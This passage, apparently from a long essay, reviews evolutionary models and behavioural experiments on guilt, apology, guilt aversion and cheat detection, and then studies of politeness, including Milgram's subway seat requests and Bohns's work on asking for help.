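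Most people, however, don't deal with strangers drawn at random from a whole population. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore placed 900 agents on a square grid, where each agent plays with and copies only its four neighbours. With a benefit of 2 and an attention cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated when the cost of guilt was between about 1 and 8, which is most of the range the two conditions allow. Non-social reformers also survived in modest numbers when the cost of guilt was intermediate and the cost of attention was between 0.1 and 1.

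The grid protects trusting agents because they can live next to each other. If a straight border separates a block of non-social reformers from a block of guiltless defectors, each reformer on the border has three reformers and one defector as neighbours, so it scores 68 using the totals in the table. The defector opposite it has only one reformer to exploit and scores 36, so the defector is more likely to copy the reformer than the reformer is to copy the defector. A lone defector inside the block of reformers would score 144, which explains why defectors are hard to get rid of, but as its neighbours copy it, it has fewer reformers to exploit.

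Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried scale-free networks, in which most of the 1,000 agents have few connections and a small number have very many. Agents averaged four connections, the same as on the grid. With a benefit of 2, the results were similar. With a benefit of 4, agents cooperated more than on the grid, and non-social guilt became common across the whole range of costs the researchers tested.

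| Population | Social guilt | Non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Survives if attention is cheap, and does best when guilt costs about 1 | Dies out |
| Grid, benefit 2 | Dominates when guilt costs about 1 to 8 and attention at most 0.1 | Survives in modest numbers at intermediate costs |
| Grid, benefit 4 | Dominates only when guilt is costly enough | Survives in modest numbers at intermediate costs |
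| Scale-free network, benefit 4 | Can thrive even when guilt is very costly, if attention is cheap | Common across the whole range of costs |

The grid results are less favourable to guilt than they first appear, because plain cooperators dominated over a wide range of costs when the benefit was 4. Plain cooperators never defect, so they never have cause for guilt, and their neighbours protect them from cheats. In a stable community where cooperation is very profitable, agents may not need guilt to keep them honest.

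The model also gives social guilt a large advantage by assuming that agents always read their partners correctly and never defect by accident. If a guiltless defector could pretend to take a penalty, a social reformer would cooperate with it and lose as much as a non-social reformer.

### Apologies that cost something

Guilt is harder to see in a person than in a simulation, but Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* notes that an apology that requires a sacrifice is a good sign of it. *When It’s Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O’Connor, 2018) examines when such apologies benefit the agents who make them, using a model where agents make mistakes and some fake remorse.

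In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each get 2 per round and two defectors each get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. After each round, there is a fixed probability that the pair plays another. When that probability is 95%, a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average. In most of their calculations, agents do the opposite of what they intended in 1% of rounds, as when a reliable contractor forgets an appointment.

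Mistakes like this do lasting harm to agents that play "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then always defecting. If two of them play 20 rounds, there is about a one-in-three chance that one of them will slip. After that they each get 1 a round instead of 2, even though both were willing to cooperate.

Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone agents also play grim trigger, but they apologise if they defect by accident and forgive a partner who apologises. Their forgiveness makes them a target for fakers, who defect in every round and apologise each time.

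Deducting points for each apology can keep fakers out. If every fake apology succeeded, a faker would get 3 points a round minus the deduction. Guilt-prone partners get close to 2 points a round, so the deduction would have to be above 1 point to make faking the worse choice. Guilt-prone agents would lose only about 0.01 points a round on average, because they slip only once in a hundred rounds. If some fake apologies fail, the faker eventually loses the partner's trust for good, so a smaller deduction is enough.

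Similarly, suppose a contractor orders the wrong tiles and leaves her client without a kitchen for a week. She apologises and takes $200 off the bill, which is worth it to her if the client then gives her work for years. A contractor who let clients down every week would have to give up $200 each time, and would soon find it cheaper to lose the clients.

Rosenstock and O'Connor find that guilt-prone agents can survive against fakers under many conditions, especially when relationships are long and guilt is hard to fake. But a population of defectors is always stable too, because one apologetic agent among them gains nothing. The outcome therefore depends on the population's starting mixture. They ran 10,000 simulations, with relationships averaging 20 rounds, to see how often guilt-prone agents would win. If 95% of fake apologies succeeded, guilt-prone agents won most often when each apology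 reduced the apologizer's score by 0.4 points. If 90% succeeded, they won most often with a reduction of 0.2 points. When fakers succeeded less often than that, any reduction made guilt-prone agents less likely to win, because sincere agents lost points and gained little protection in return.

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) uses this result to revise Frank's idea that guilt works by being visible. Unlike anger or fear, guilt has no characteristic facial expression, so people can't identify a guilty person just by looking. O'Connor thinks guilt works largely by leading people to make amends that require sacrifice. If others can also judge sincerity a little better than chance, smaller amends are enough, and guilt is more likely to evolve. This helps explain why guilty people accept punishment, punish themselves and pay compensation, which can look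 like defects of guilt. If they didn't, their apologies would be no more credible than a faker's.

Rosenstock and O'Connor also describe two benefits that guilt can have before anyone has done wrong. It can keep people from provoking retaliation or punishment, and it can keep them committed to a risky joint project. Their example of such a project is a stag hunt, an assurance game in which two hunters get the most food if both keep hunting the stag, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter who would feel guilty about leaving is more likely to stay, but if his partner leaves, he gets nothing.

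### Guilt after the wrong

The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem argue that the best-known evolutionary accounts of guilt, including Frank's, are incomplete. These accounts mainly explain how the prospect of guilt stops people from breaking norms that make cooperation possible, but not why people benefit from feeling guilty once they have broken a norm and can't undo it. An ancestor who dreaded guilt but never felt any afterwards would seem to have had the benefits of cooperation without the pain. Ramsey and Deem's own account gives more weight to empathy and to what guilty people do after a wrong.

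The apology model partly meets this complaint, because its guilt-prone agents benefit entirely from what they do after defecting. However, Rosenstock and O'Connor admit that their model doesn't show how these agents came to both apologise and accept apologies, only that the two habits can last once joined. Neither habit is much use alone. An agent who apologises to unforgiving partners gives up some payoff for nothing, and an agent who forgives in a population without sincere apologies only helps fakers. Empathy might help explain how the habits came together, since it could make a person both sorry for a victim and willing to forgive someone who is visibly suffering.

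One critic replies that Ramsey and Deem haven't distinguished guilt from shame clearly enough to show which one they have explained. The critic thinks empathy may matter more to the evolution of shame, and doubts that natural selection produced guilt for a distinct purpose. That doubt would fit Heyes's account, in which children learn guilt. The models don't settle whether natural selection produced guilt because, as Rosenstock and O'Connor point out, successful behaviour can spread by imitation as well as by inheritance.

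### Groups that punish

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017) modelled groups rather than pairs, and asked when people would come to follow a norm for its own sake. Group members decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish those who don't. At first, members care only about material gains and losses, but natural selection can increase the weight they give to following the norm itself.

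Gavrilets and Richerson found that this weight grew under a wide range of conditions. It grew more easily, and changed behaviour much more, if the group promoted punishing people who didn't contribute. Promoting contributions alone had little effect.

Most individuals in these models developed a moderate conscience, weighing the norm against what they would lose by following it. In some cases, a small minority would also make extreme sacrifices for the group, while norms had no influence on another minority. The second minority resembles Hume's sensible knave, and such individuals can apparently persist even when selection generally favours internalising norms.

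### Agents that learn a moral rule

Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi have studied artificial agents that learn through reinforcement learning instead of copying each other. Each agent tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. A selfish agent's reward is its score in the game. One type of moral agent instead receives an internal penalty whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

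This penalty resembles social guilt because it doesn't apply when the agent defects against a partner who has just defected. But the agent only has to observe what its partner did, which is much easier to find out and harder to fake than whether the partner feels guilty.

The dollar payoffs from the first section show how such a penalty could affect both sides. Against a partner who always cooperates, a selfish agent that has learned to defect earns $5 a round and its partner earns nothing. An agent that has learned to avoid the penalty cooperates, and both earn $3. The penalty therefore costs the agent $2 a round but raises the pair's joint income from $5 to $6. Against a partner who plays tit-for-tat, the agent loses almost nothing by cooperating, because defecting wouldn't have paid for long.

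An agent that learns only from the penalty has no reason to prefer defending itself to cooperating when its partner defects, so a selfish partner may be able to exploit it. To protect itself reliably, the agent would also have to care about its own score or about resisting betrayal.

### From simulations to people

These results all show that guilt can be advantageous if certain conditions hold, which refutes the claim that a painful conscience must always lose to a painless one. Rosenstock and O'Connor present their findings as conditions that other researchers can compare with the evidence about early human life. They expect that small groups in which people dealt with each other for years would have met the condition that relationships be long.

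Simulations can't show how often the conditions hold today. We can measure some of them, such as how long people deal with each other and how well they detect a false apology. Others are harder to match with anything real. A contractor may lose two nights' sleep to guilt, but we can't convert that into points, and in the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues the difference between 1 point and 3 can determine whether guilt survives.

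The models also don't show whether an agent has to feel guilt to succeed. A contractor could apologise, knock $200 off the bill and keep every later appointment out of prudence, without feeling any remorse, and she would score the same as one who felt guilty. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept that guilt isn't the only thing that could produce such behaviour. They are trying to explain why humans have guilt, given that they do, so they need only show that guilt was one way of getting people to make amends.

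In a single deal, the prudent contractor would still cheat if she could, while the guilt-prone one might not. But in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, social guilt can't outscore guiltless defection in a single round, whatever the size of the guilt penalty.

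## Experiments on guilt in ordinary people

Psychologists and economists have paid volunteers to play the trust game and variants of it to test whether guilt-prone people are more honest with strangers. Other experiments have found that guilt can cause harm. A third group of experiments tests whether people can tell who is honest, as Frank's model assumes.

### Who returns the money

In *Who Is Trustworthy?*, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) report six studies of trustworthiness, which they define as fulfilling what another person expects of you. In the first, 401 Americans each played online with a partner who could keep $1 or pass it on. A passed dollar grew to $2.50, and the volunteer then either kept all of it or returned half. The partner was a confederate of the researchers and always passed the dollar, so every volunteer faced the same choice.

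The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire on guilt-proneness. In one item from these studies, you rate how likely you would be to feel bad if you broke the photocopier at work out of frustration and left without telling anyone. The table compares the highest-scoring quarter of volunteers with the lowest-scoring quarter, except in the last row, which compares the top and bottom thirds.

| Study | Trustworthy choice | Least guilt-prone | Most guilt-prone |
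|---|---|---|---|
| First (401 people online) | Return $1.25 of $2.50 | 36% | 65% |
| Second (139 in a laboratory) | Return 3 of 6 lottery tickets | 35% | 54% |
| Third (399 online) | Tell the truth | 57% | 82% |
| Fourth (about 300 students and others) | Return 3 of 6 lottery tickets | 33% | 52% |
| Sixth (552 online) | Return half | 52% | 73% |

The difference in the second study could be chance on its own, but all five point the same way.

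The third study tested honesty. The volunteer knew that a jar held an even sum of money and told a partner that it was either odd or even. The partner could believe the message or pay to check it, and a lie benefited the volunteer only if the partner believed it. According to game theory, players who cared only about money would tell the truth two thirds of the time. The most guilt-prone quarter of volunteers told the truth more often than that, and the least guilt-prone quarter told it less often.

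In the first study, about 51% of people with average guilt-proneness returned the money. People one standard deviation above average had 1.64 times the odds of returning it, which works out to about 63%, because odds are the chance of returning the money divided by the chance of keeping it. A summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, mistakenly describes them as 1.6 times more likely to return the money, which would mean that about 82% did.

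Guilt-proneness still predicted behaviour better than the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Agreeable people were somewhat more honest in the third study, but the link became too weak to distinguish from chance once the analysis included guilt-proneness. This is partly to be expected, since a questionnaire about secret misdeeds is closer to the temptation in the game than one about being warm or talkative. Levine and colleagues didn't measure honesty–humility, a sixth trait that earlier researchers had linked to returning money.

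In the fifth study, a partner with $20 sent the participant either $2 or all $20, and the amount tripled. When the partner had sent everything, participants returned about $3 more for each standard deviation of guilt-proneness. When the partner had sent only $2, guilt-proneness made no difference. Guilt-prone people therefore seem to respond to trust rather than simply being more generous, which may protect them from partners who offer little and hope for a lot.

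### Who gains from the honesty

In these games, honesty benefits the player's partner. In the first study, the most guilt-prone quarter of players earned an average of $1.69 from their choice, and the least guilt-prone quarter earned $2.05. The 36-cent difference went to the partners of the more guilt-prone players, because each pair's total was $2.50 whichever option the player chose.

Guilt-prone people could make up the loss if others chose them as partners more often. But a partner who passes on $1 in the hope of getting $1.25 back needs at least an 80% chance of getting it to break even. The most guilt-prone quarter returned the money 65% of the time, so trusting one of them brought back 81 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for one of the least guilt-prone. Levine and colleagues advise people to "trust the guilt-prone", who were clearly the better choice, but a partner who cared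 only about money would have trusted neither group.

Before the game in the sixth study, some volunteers read a code of conduct that stressed responsibility towards other people, and others read instructions to look out for themselves. Return rates were higher for those who read the code, among both the least guilt-prone (63%, against 39%) and the most guilt-prone (86%, against 61%). Only the guilt-prone people who had read the code were reliable enough that a partner would have profited by trusting them.

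A short text therefore made about as much difference as a large gap in guilt-proneness. This is weak evidence that employers can get honest behaviour without hiring people with a strong conscience, because nobody in the study read a neutral text. The code may have made people more honest, or the selfish instructions may have made them less honest. The volunteers also played within minutes of reading, while a company's code has to work months later.

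### Responsibility or fear of feeling bad

Levine and colleagues think that guilt-prone people return money because they feel responsible for the person who trusted them. In the fourth study, students imagined playing the game and rated how much various considerations would affect their choice. They later played a similar game in an online survey. Guilt-prone students expected to feel more responsible for their partner, and this accounted statistically for their greater honesty. They also expected to feel guiltier about keeping everything and happier about sharing, but neither expectation explained their behaviour once the analysis included responsibility.

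If this is right, a guilt-prone contractor who returns an overpayment is thinking mainly about what she owes the client and hardly at all about avoiding guilt. That would fit Dill and Darwall's view of conscience as holding oneself accountable.

The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that guilt-proneness predicts honesty. Students' ratings of how responsible and how guilty they expected to feel were strongly correlated (0.81), so it is hard to separate their effects. Also, one of the responsibility questions asked how morally obliged the students felt to share the money, and people who have decided to share will tend to rate that highly, whatever their reason.

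### Guilt after a selfish choice

Guilt-proneness affects people before they act, while Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) studied what people do after they have behaved selfishly. Student volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and partway through, some wrote about a time they had felt guilty. Among students who had mostly defected until then, those who wrote about guilt cooperated more afterwards than those who didn't. The guilt they wrote about had nothing to do with the game, so its effect apparently carried over from one part of life to another.

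In Ketelaar and Au's second experiment, students divided money in an ultimatum game and returned a week later to play again. Those who had felt guilty about a selfish first offer tended to make a more generous one the second time. Ketelaar and Au suggest that people treat the bad feeling as information about how selfishness will hurt them in the long run. This would make guilt useful to impatient people, as Frank proposed. But the experiment did not induce guilt, so the students who felt it may have been kinder people who had made one uncharacteristically selfish offer.

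*Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* describes a repeated game about sharing household electricity. Players who were angry at others for taking too much retaliated, and more people then defected. Guilt led players to repair the damage, and cooperation recovered. Selfish and prosocial players reported the same amount of anger, but the prosocial players were less likely to act on it. So guilt may help a group partly by offsetting the harm that anger causes.

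### Guilt aversion

Economists have a more exact idea of what a guilty player is trying to avoid. In game theory, guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Suppose that you can cooperate or defect, and that your partner receives *x* if you cooperate and *y* if you defect. If she thinks you will cooperate with probability *τ*, she expects *τx* + (1 − *τ*)*y* on average. By defecting, you leave her with *y*, which is *τ*(*x* − *y*) less than she expected. Your guilt is that disappointment multiplied by your sensitivity to guilt, *γ*. You therefore cooperate if

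payoff from defecting − *γτ*(*x* − *y*) < payoff from cooperating.

Nihonsugi, Numano and Haruno (2021), in *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*, give an example from their trust game. If the player defects, he gets 910 yen and his partner gets 220. If he cooperates, he gets 650 and she gets 780. Defecting therefore gains him 260 yen and costs her 560. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he will cooperate, so defecting would disappoint her by 0.8 × 560, or 448 yen. If *γ* is the weight he gives to her disappointment, he cooperates when 448*γ* is more than 260, so *γ* has to be above about 0.58.

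The partner's expectation matters as much as the money. If she were certain he would cooperate, a guilt sensitivity above 0.46 would be enough to make him do so. If she thought there was only a 60% chance, he would need a sensitivity above 0.77. Someone who simply cared about his partner's income would behave the same in all three cases.

This lets other people exploit a guilt-averse player. A player with a guilt sensitivity of 0.5 defects against a partner who is 80% sure he will cooperate, but he cooperates if she pretends to be certain. A client could likewise tell a guilt-averse contractor that he is counting on her to finish by Christmas, whether or not he expects her to.

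Nihonsugi and colleagues had 52 people play 45 rounds of such games in a brain scanner, and 4,723 people play online. The researchers could best predict the choices by assuming that players cared about their own money, guilt in this sense, and the gap between their own payoff and their partner's. Men gave more weight to guilt than women did, while women in the scanner study gave more weight to the gap. *Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* (Nihonsugi, Tanaka and Haruno, 2022) again found stronger guilt aversion in men in both countries, with 294 and 347 participants.

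In Levine and colleagues' studies, though, women scored higher than men on guilt-proneness. The questionnaires and the game may therefore measure different things, although researchers call both guilt. For example, a person can feel terrible about breaking a photocopier without paying close attention to what a stranger expects.

### What a promise adds

Guilt aversion could explain why people keep promises that nobody can punish them for breaking. In *Promises & Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2004) tested this with a game between two people, A and B. If A stays out of the partnership, each gets $5. If A joins, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise.

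Because of the die, an A who receives nothing can't tell whether B cheated or A was just unlucky, much as a client with a cracked floor may not know whether the contractor did poor work or the house has settled. Economists call this hidden action. B can't lose his reputation with A, and if both care only about money, A stays out.

In some sessions, B could first send A an anonymous message. Refusing to roll gains B $4 and costs A $10 on average. If B thinks A is 40% sure he will roll, he needs a guilt sensitivity above 1 to roll. If he promises to roll and thinks this has made A 80% sure, a sensitivity above 0.5 is enough. Making the promise can therefore lead B to keep it, because it raises the expectation that he would feel guilty about disappointing.

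Players in both roles cooperated more than twice as often when B had promised to roll, and successful partnerships were more than four times as common. A conscience can therefore benefit B in this game, since an honest B gets $10 if A trusts them and $5 if A doesn't. But a B who is trusted and then cheats still does best, with $14.

The promises may not have caused all of the extra honesty, because Bs chose whether to make them, and those who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. It is also unclear whether expectations caused behaviour. In sessions without messages, Bs who rolled guessed on average that A saw a 54% chance of their rolling, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 40%. This looks like guilt aversion, but honest people may simply assume that others expect honesty.

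### When players learn what their partners expect

The false consensus effect is psychologists' name for this tendency to think that others see things as we do. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) removed the effect by asking one player to guess how people in the other role would behave, then showing that guess to the other player before he chose. The first player earned money for an accurate guess and didn't know the other player would see it, so she had no reason to exaggerate. If people are guilt-averse, those who see a higher guess should give more.

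| Game | Decisions studied | What players did on average | Correlation with the partner's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Sweden | 84 | Gave 24% of the money | −0.08 |
| Trust game, Norway | 88 | Returned 43% of the money | 0.09 |
| Hidden-action game, Norway | 44 | 61% rolled the die | −0.07 |

All three correlations are close to zero. In the hidden-action game, which copied Charness and Dufwenberg's, the players who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses (42% on average) than those who didn't (46%). Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that guilt about letting the other person down had at most a small effect, and that the false consensus effect may explain the earlier findings.

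The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. With 88 decisions, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one of almost 0.3. Still, a motive that mattered as much as the formula suggests should have shown up in at least one of the games. The players gave away plenty of money, so they may have had other motives for generosity, such as pride, shame or a wish to share.

Differences in design may explain why Nihonsugi and colleagues found guilt aversion. Their players saw a partner's expectation in each of 45 rounds, which makes the number hard to ignore. The researchers had also set those numbers themselves, always at 60% or more, although the players thought they came from real partners. In Ellingsen and colleagues' experiments, each player saw one real guess, and some guesses were very low or very high. Loukas Balafoutas and Helena Fornwagner (2017) found that dictators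 gave more as the recipient's expectation rose to a certain point, then gave less as it rose further. Perhaps people feel guilty about disappointing a reasonable expectation but resent one that seems greedy.

Another possibility is that people react to a partner's expectations in opposite ways. A guilt-averse player returns more to a partner who expects a lot. A player who wants to repay kindness may return less, because investing in the hope of a large profit isn't very kind. If both types are common, the average correlation between expectations and amounts returned could be zero. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, looked for this pattern in the trust game and found little evidence of it.

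Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because the other person expects them to. After players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner, who might have received a promise from somebody else. Players thought the new partner expected about as much as the old one had, but they were more likely to behave well towards someone they had personally made a promise to. They seem to have felt bound by their own word, which is closer to an internalised norm than to a worry about disappointing people.

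Cartwright (2019) reviews trust-game and dictator-game experiments and concludes that the evidence is consistent with both guilt aversion and following an internalised norm, which are hard to tell apart. Either would make a person more trustworthy than someone who acts purely on calculation. The difference matters most to people who want to manipulate others, because pretending to have high expectations works on guilt aversion but not on a fixed rule. Both may influence behaviour, along with differences in character. *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) reports that people who tend to judge their own misdeeds harshly behaved better in a partnership game, in addition to the effects of promises and of what they thought others expected.

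### Repaying a victim with someone else's money

Most experiments on guilt involve only two people, so anything a guilty player does for the victim looks good. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2011) added a third person. They made volunteers feel guilty towards someone, for example by having them recall or imagine a wrong, and then had them divide money or other resources between themselves, the victim and somebody uninvolved. Guilty volunteers gave the victim more than other volunteers did, but they took the extra mostly from the third person's share and kept about as much for themselves as the others did.

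A guilty contractor might do the same thing without noticing. If she forgets to order one client's cupboards, she may make up for it by sending him the fitter she had booked for another client that week. The first client gets his kitchen and she feels better, but the second client has to wait because of her mistake.

This weakens the case for guilt as a means to a moral aim. A person who wants to treat all her clients fairly will do so less well if guilt makes one of them seem more important than the rest, just as empathy led people to move Sheri up the waiting list. It is also a problem for Rosenstock and O'Connor's explanation of guilt. In their model, apologies keep out fakers only because the person apologising bears a loss. If guilty people shift that loss to someone else, fakers can easily do so too.

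The volunteers in De Hooge and colleagues' experiments had to divide a fixed amount, so they could help the victim only by taking something from somebody. Outside the laboratory, a guilty person can often make amends by giving her own time or doing extra work that leaves nobody worse off. The experiments show that guilt doesn't reliably make people choose those options.

### Self-punishment

Guilty people sometimes can't make amends, because the victim has died, moved away or refuses to talk. Rob Nelissen and Marcel Zeelenberg (2009) found that they may then punish themselves. In one study, people who imagined being guilty with no chance of making amends were more likely to deny themselves a pleasure. In the other, guilty participants penalised themselves unless they could compensate the victim. The researchers called this the Dobby effect, after the house-elf in the Harry Potter books who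 hurts himself when he disobeys his masters.

These volunteers apparently preferred making amends, and punished themselves only as a substitute. If guilt were just aggression turned inward, as Nietzsche thought, guilty people should hurt themselves whether or not they could make amends.

People who punish themselves out of guilt may benefit if others see it. O'Connor suggests that a person who visibly suffers for a wrong is easier to believe and forgive. A contractor who cancels her holiday because she can't trace a client she overcharged gets no such benefit. She loses the holiday, and the client gains nothing. Kaplow and Shavell count this kind of waste against guilt when they compare guilt with a tax.

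### Guilt and depression

Guilt does the most serious harm to people who feel it out of proportion to anything they have done. Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott (2013) report in their review, *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, that about half of patients with major depression have excessive guilt, which psychiatrists count among the main symptoms. In one study of women with recurrent depression, feelings of worthlessness and excessive guilt best distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those who hadn't.

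Much of this guilt isn't about a wrong that the person committed and could make amends for. Survivor guilt is feeling to blame for doing better than others. Doctors noticed it in soldiers who survived a grenade explosion that killed their comrades, and in transplant patients who knew that others were still waiting for an organ. Omnipotent responsibility guilt is feeling responsible for events outside one's control.

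One study found that people who had completely recovered from depression still scored higher on both kinds of guilt than people who had never had it, although their levels of shame were normal. Pulcu and colleagues suggest that a tendency towards such guilt may make people vulnerable to depression, or that depression may leave the tendency behind. Testing people only after they have recovered can't show which came first.

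The guilt-prone people in Levine and colleagues' studies weren't necessarily on their way to depression. The questionnaires mostly covered things a person did and could put right. A meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues, described by Pulcu and colleagues, found that depressive symptoms are more closely linked to shame than to ordinary guilt. They are no more closely linked to shame than to two unhealthy forms of guilt, which are guilt about events beyond one's control and guilt that doesn't suit the situation. Shame and ordinary guilt may differ partly because blame for an act can end when the person changes her behaviour, while blame for what she is gives her nothing definite to change.

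Guilt and shame are harder to distinguish in practice. In another study, people recorded their feelings on handheld devices during the day, and those with depression were worse than others at telling their negative emotions apart. Some of what they report as guilt may therefore be shame. Soares's advice to feel the punch in the gut and then move on is sensible for people who can do that, but a depressed person may be unable to choose how long her guilt lasts.

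### Telling cooperators from cheats

In Frank's model, a conscience benefits its owner only if other people can recognise it. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can. Volunteers who didn't know each other talked in groups of three, for half an hour in the longer sessions. Each then went to a separate room, played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and predicted what those two would do.

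About 74% of the choices were cooperative, so random predictions of cooperation would have been right about 74% of the time, and random predictions of defection about 26% of the time. The volunteers did better, with about 81% of their predictions of cooperation and about 57% of their predictions of defection proving right.

| Prediction | Right by chance | Right after talking |
|---|---|---|
| "Will cooperate" | About 74% | About 81% |
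| "Will defect" | About 26% | About 57% |

So people can detect some cheats, but they miss most of them. The volunteers predicted defection less than a fifth of the time, and the figures above imply that about three defections in five came from players whose partners had expected them to cooperate. In the goggles example, cooperators couldn't survive if even one cheat in five passed as honest. On these numbers, honest people who relied only on half an hour's conversation would lose out to cheats.

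Frank's theory may not need strangers to be so good at this. In his favourite illustration, you have lost an envelope of cash with your name on it at a concert. He asks whether you know anyone, other than a relative, who you are sure would return it. Most people say they do, and they usually name friends of many years. A contractor's regular clients have also had more than half an hour to judge her, although they may rely more on her record than on any sign of guilt.

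Later experiments also found that people can predict each other's choices under some conditions. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay (2016) ran three new studies in which players knew before they talked that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. They also combined the results of all the replications they could find, and confirmed that people's predictions are better than chance. But when Joseph Manson and colleagues (2013) told students about the game only after a conversation, raters who tried to guess the students' choices from the conversations couldn't pick out the defectors.

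The difference may lie in what people talk about. Players who know about the game before they talk can discuss it, ask each other what they will do, and make promises. Charness and Dufwenberg found that cooperation was much more common when players made promises. A player who believes a promise will therefore often be right, even if she can't read anything in the other person's face.

Jan Verplaetse and colleagues (2007) tested faces alone by showing judges photographs of players. The judges could distinguish defectors from cooperators better than chance in pictures taken at the moment of a real decision, but not in neutral pictures or pictures from a practice round. If a cheat's face reveals his intention only while he is deciding to cheat, a client who meets him a week earlier will learn little from looking at him.

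## Experiments on courtesy and rudeness

Courtesy is easier than guilt to study by experiment because it is easier to observe. A client notices immediately how a contractor speaks to him, but he can rarely tell whether she would feel guilty about cheating him. Researchers can have someone insult a team of doctors, or send well-mannered students to do something that feels rude, and record what happens.

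### What politeness protects

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argue that people want others to think well of them and want to be free from imposition. Criticism threatens a person's standing, and a request threatens his freedom. Brown and Levinson propose that speakers judge how serious such a threat is by adding up their social distance from the listener, the listener's power over them, and how much of an imposition their culture considers the criticism or request to be. The larger the total, the more they soften what they say.

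The contractor can therefore tell her apprentice to move the tiles, but she asks a new client whether he would mind terribly if she left them in his hall overnight. If even that feels like too much, she may remark that it looks like rain. The client can then offer the hall unasked or avoid having to refuse, though he may also miss the hint.

The philosopher Sarah Buss argues in *Appearing Respectful* (1999) that good manners directly express respect for people, whereas on this account they could be just a way of avoiding friction. Suppose the contractor pays her apprentice well and trains him carefully, but never greets or thanks him. She has done him no material harm, but on Buss's view she has failed morally by not acknowledging that he matters.

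In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot used etiquette to question the authority of morality. Her example was the rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies even to someone who thinks it is silly, but nobody calls him irrational for ignoring it. Many philosophers have held that moral rules are different because they give everyone a reason to obey, whatever they want. Foot found nothing that would supply such a reason. She suggested that moral rules may feel inescapable because of how strictly people teach them.

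Buss and Foot could both be right. Rudeness may wrong people, as Buss thinks, without giving someone who doesn't care about them any reason to avoid it. If so, the sensible knave makes no mistake when he is rude to people who can't affect him. Most people would still find it hard to copy him, because even a minor rule of etiquette can feel inescapable to someone who has internalised it.

### Asking for a seat

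In 1972 the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent ten students into the New York subway to ask strangers for their seats. The students worked in pairs, one asking and the other observing, and used four versions of the request. Three decades later, Luo interviewed several of them for *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (2004).

| What the student did | Riders who agreed |
|---|---|
| Asked for the seat without giving a reason | 68% |
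| First let the rider overhear a conversation about asking for a seat | 42% |
| Said it was hard to read a book standing up | 38% |
| Handed the rider a written request | About 50% |

The 68% figure comes from 41 riders and includes some who moved over to make room. Riders were more generous than the students had expected, but the students found asking extremely hard. The first volunteer had promised 20 attempts and gave up after 14. Another student was afraid she would vomit. When Milgram tried it himself, he couldn't get the words out at first. Once he had taken a man's seat, he felt as if he "were going to perish." He put his head between his knees and felt his face go pale.

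Part of this may have been fear of how riders would react, and one man lectured a student about manners. But Milgram felt worst after he already had the seat, when he no longer feared a refusal. He felt he had to look ill enough to justify having asked. This is close to the definition of an internalised norm, although other passengers could still see and judge him.

A tired passenger who followed the norm would miss out on a seat that she could probably have had by asking. Nautilus' *Seeing a Superhero on the Subway Makes People More Likely to Surrender* describes a recent experiment in Milan in which a woman who looked pregnant boarded a crowded train and waited. Passengers offered her a seat in only 38% of the ordinary trials. The cities and decades are too different for a strict comparison, but healthy students who asked for a seat apparently got one more often than she did by waiting.

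The riders' own courtesy may have disadvantaged them too. More of them refused when they had a few seconds to prepare, which suggests that some of those who agreed to the plain request couldn't think of a polite way to say no. They gave up a seat to someone who had no greater need of it. If everybody lost the inhibition about asking, seats would change hands more often, but the number of seats would stay the same. The total benefit would rise only if the people asking usually needed the seats more than the people giving them up.

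### Help that people don't ask for

Many favours help the person who asks much more than they inconvenience the helper. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake (later Bohns) had volunteers predict how many strangers would agree to such a favour, and then ask for it. In one task, according to Stanford GSB (2013), volunteers expected to ask about ten people to borrow three phones, but they needed to ask only six.

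The same mistake can hinder a moral aim, since a charity loses donations when pessimism stops people from asking for them. Rigoglioso (2008) reports that Flynn and Lake also studied people raising money for the Leukemia and Lymphoma Society. These fundraisers expected to approach 50% more people than they needed to, and underestimated the average donation by $17.

By 2016 Bohns and her colleagues had run studies in which volunteers approached more than 14,000 strangers. In her review *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, she reports that the volunteers underestimated agreement by 48% on average. The finding has held up in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and China, according to Bohns, Newark and Xu (2016), in *For a Dollar, Would You…?*

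Bohns and her co-authors think politeness causes part of the error. A person asking a favour apologises and gives profuse thanks, which makes the favour seem large to her, while the person she asks says it is no trouble, which makes it seem small to him. She also takes her own discomfort as a sign that her request is unreasonable. To test this, the researchers gave some volunteers a small sum to offer in return. The money made little difference to how many strangers agreed, but these volunteers' predictions were more accurate. They seem to have thought of the request as a deal rather than an imposition.

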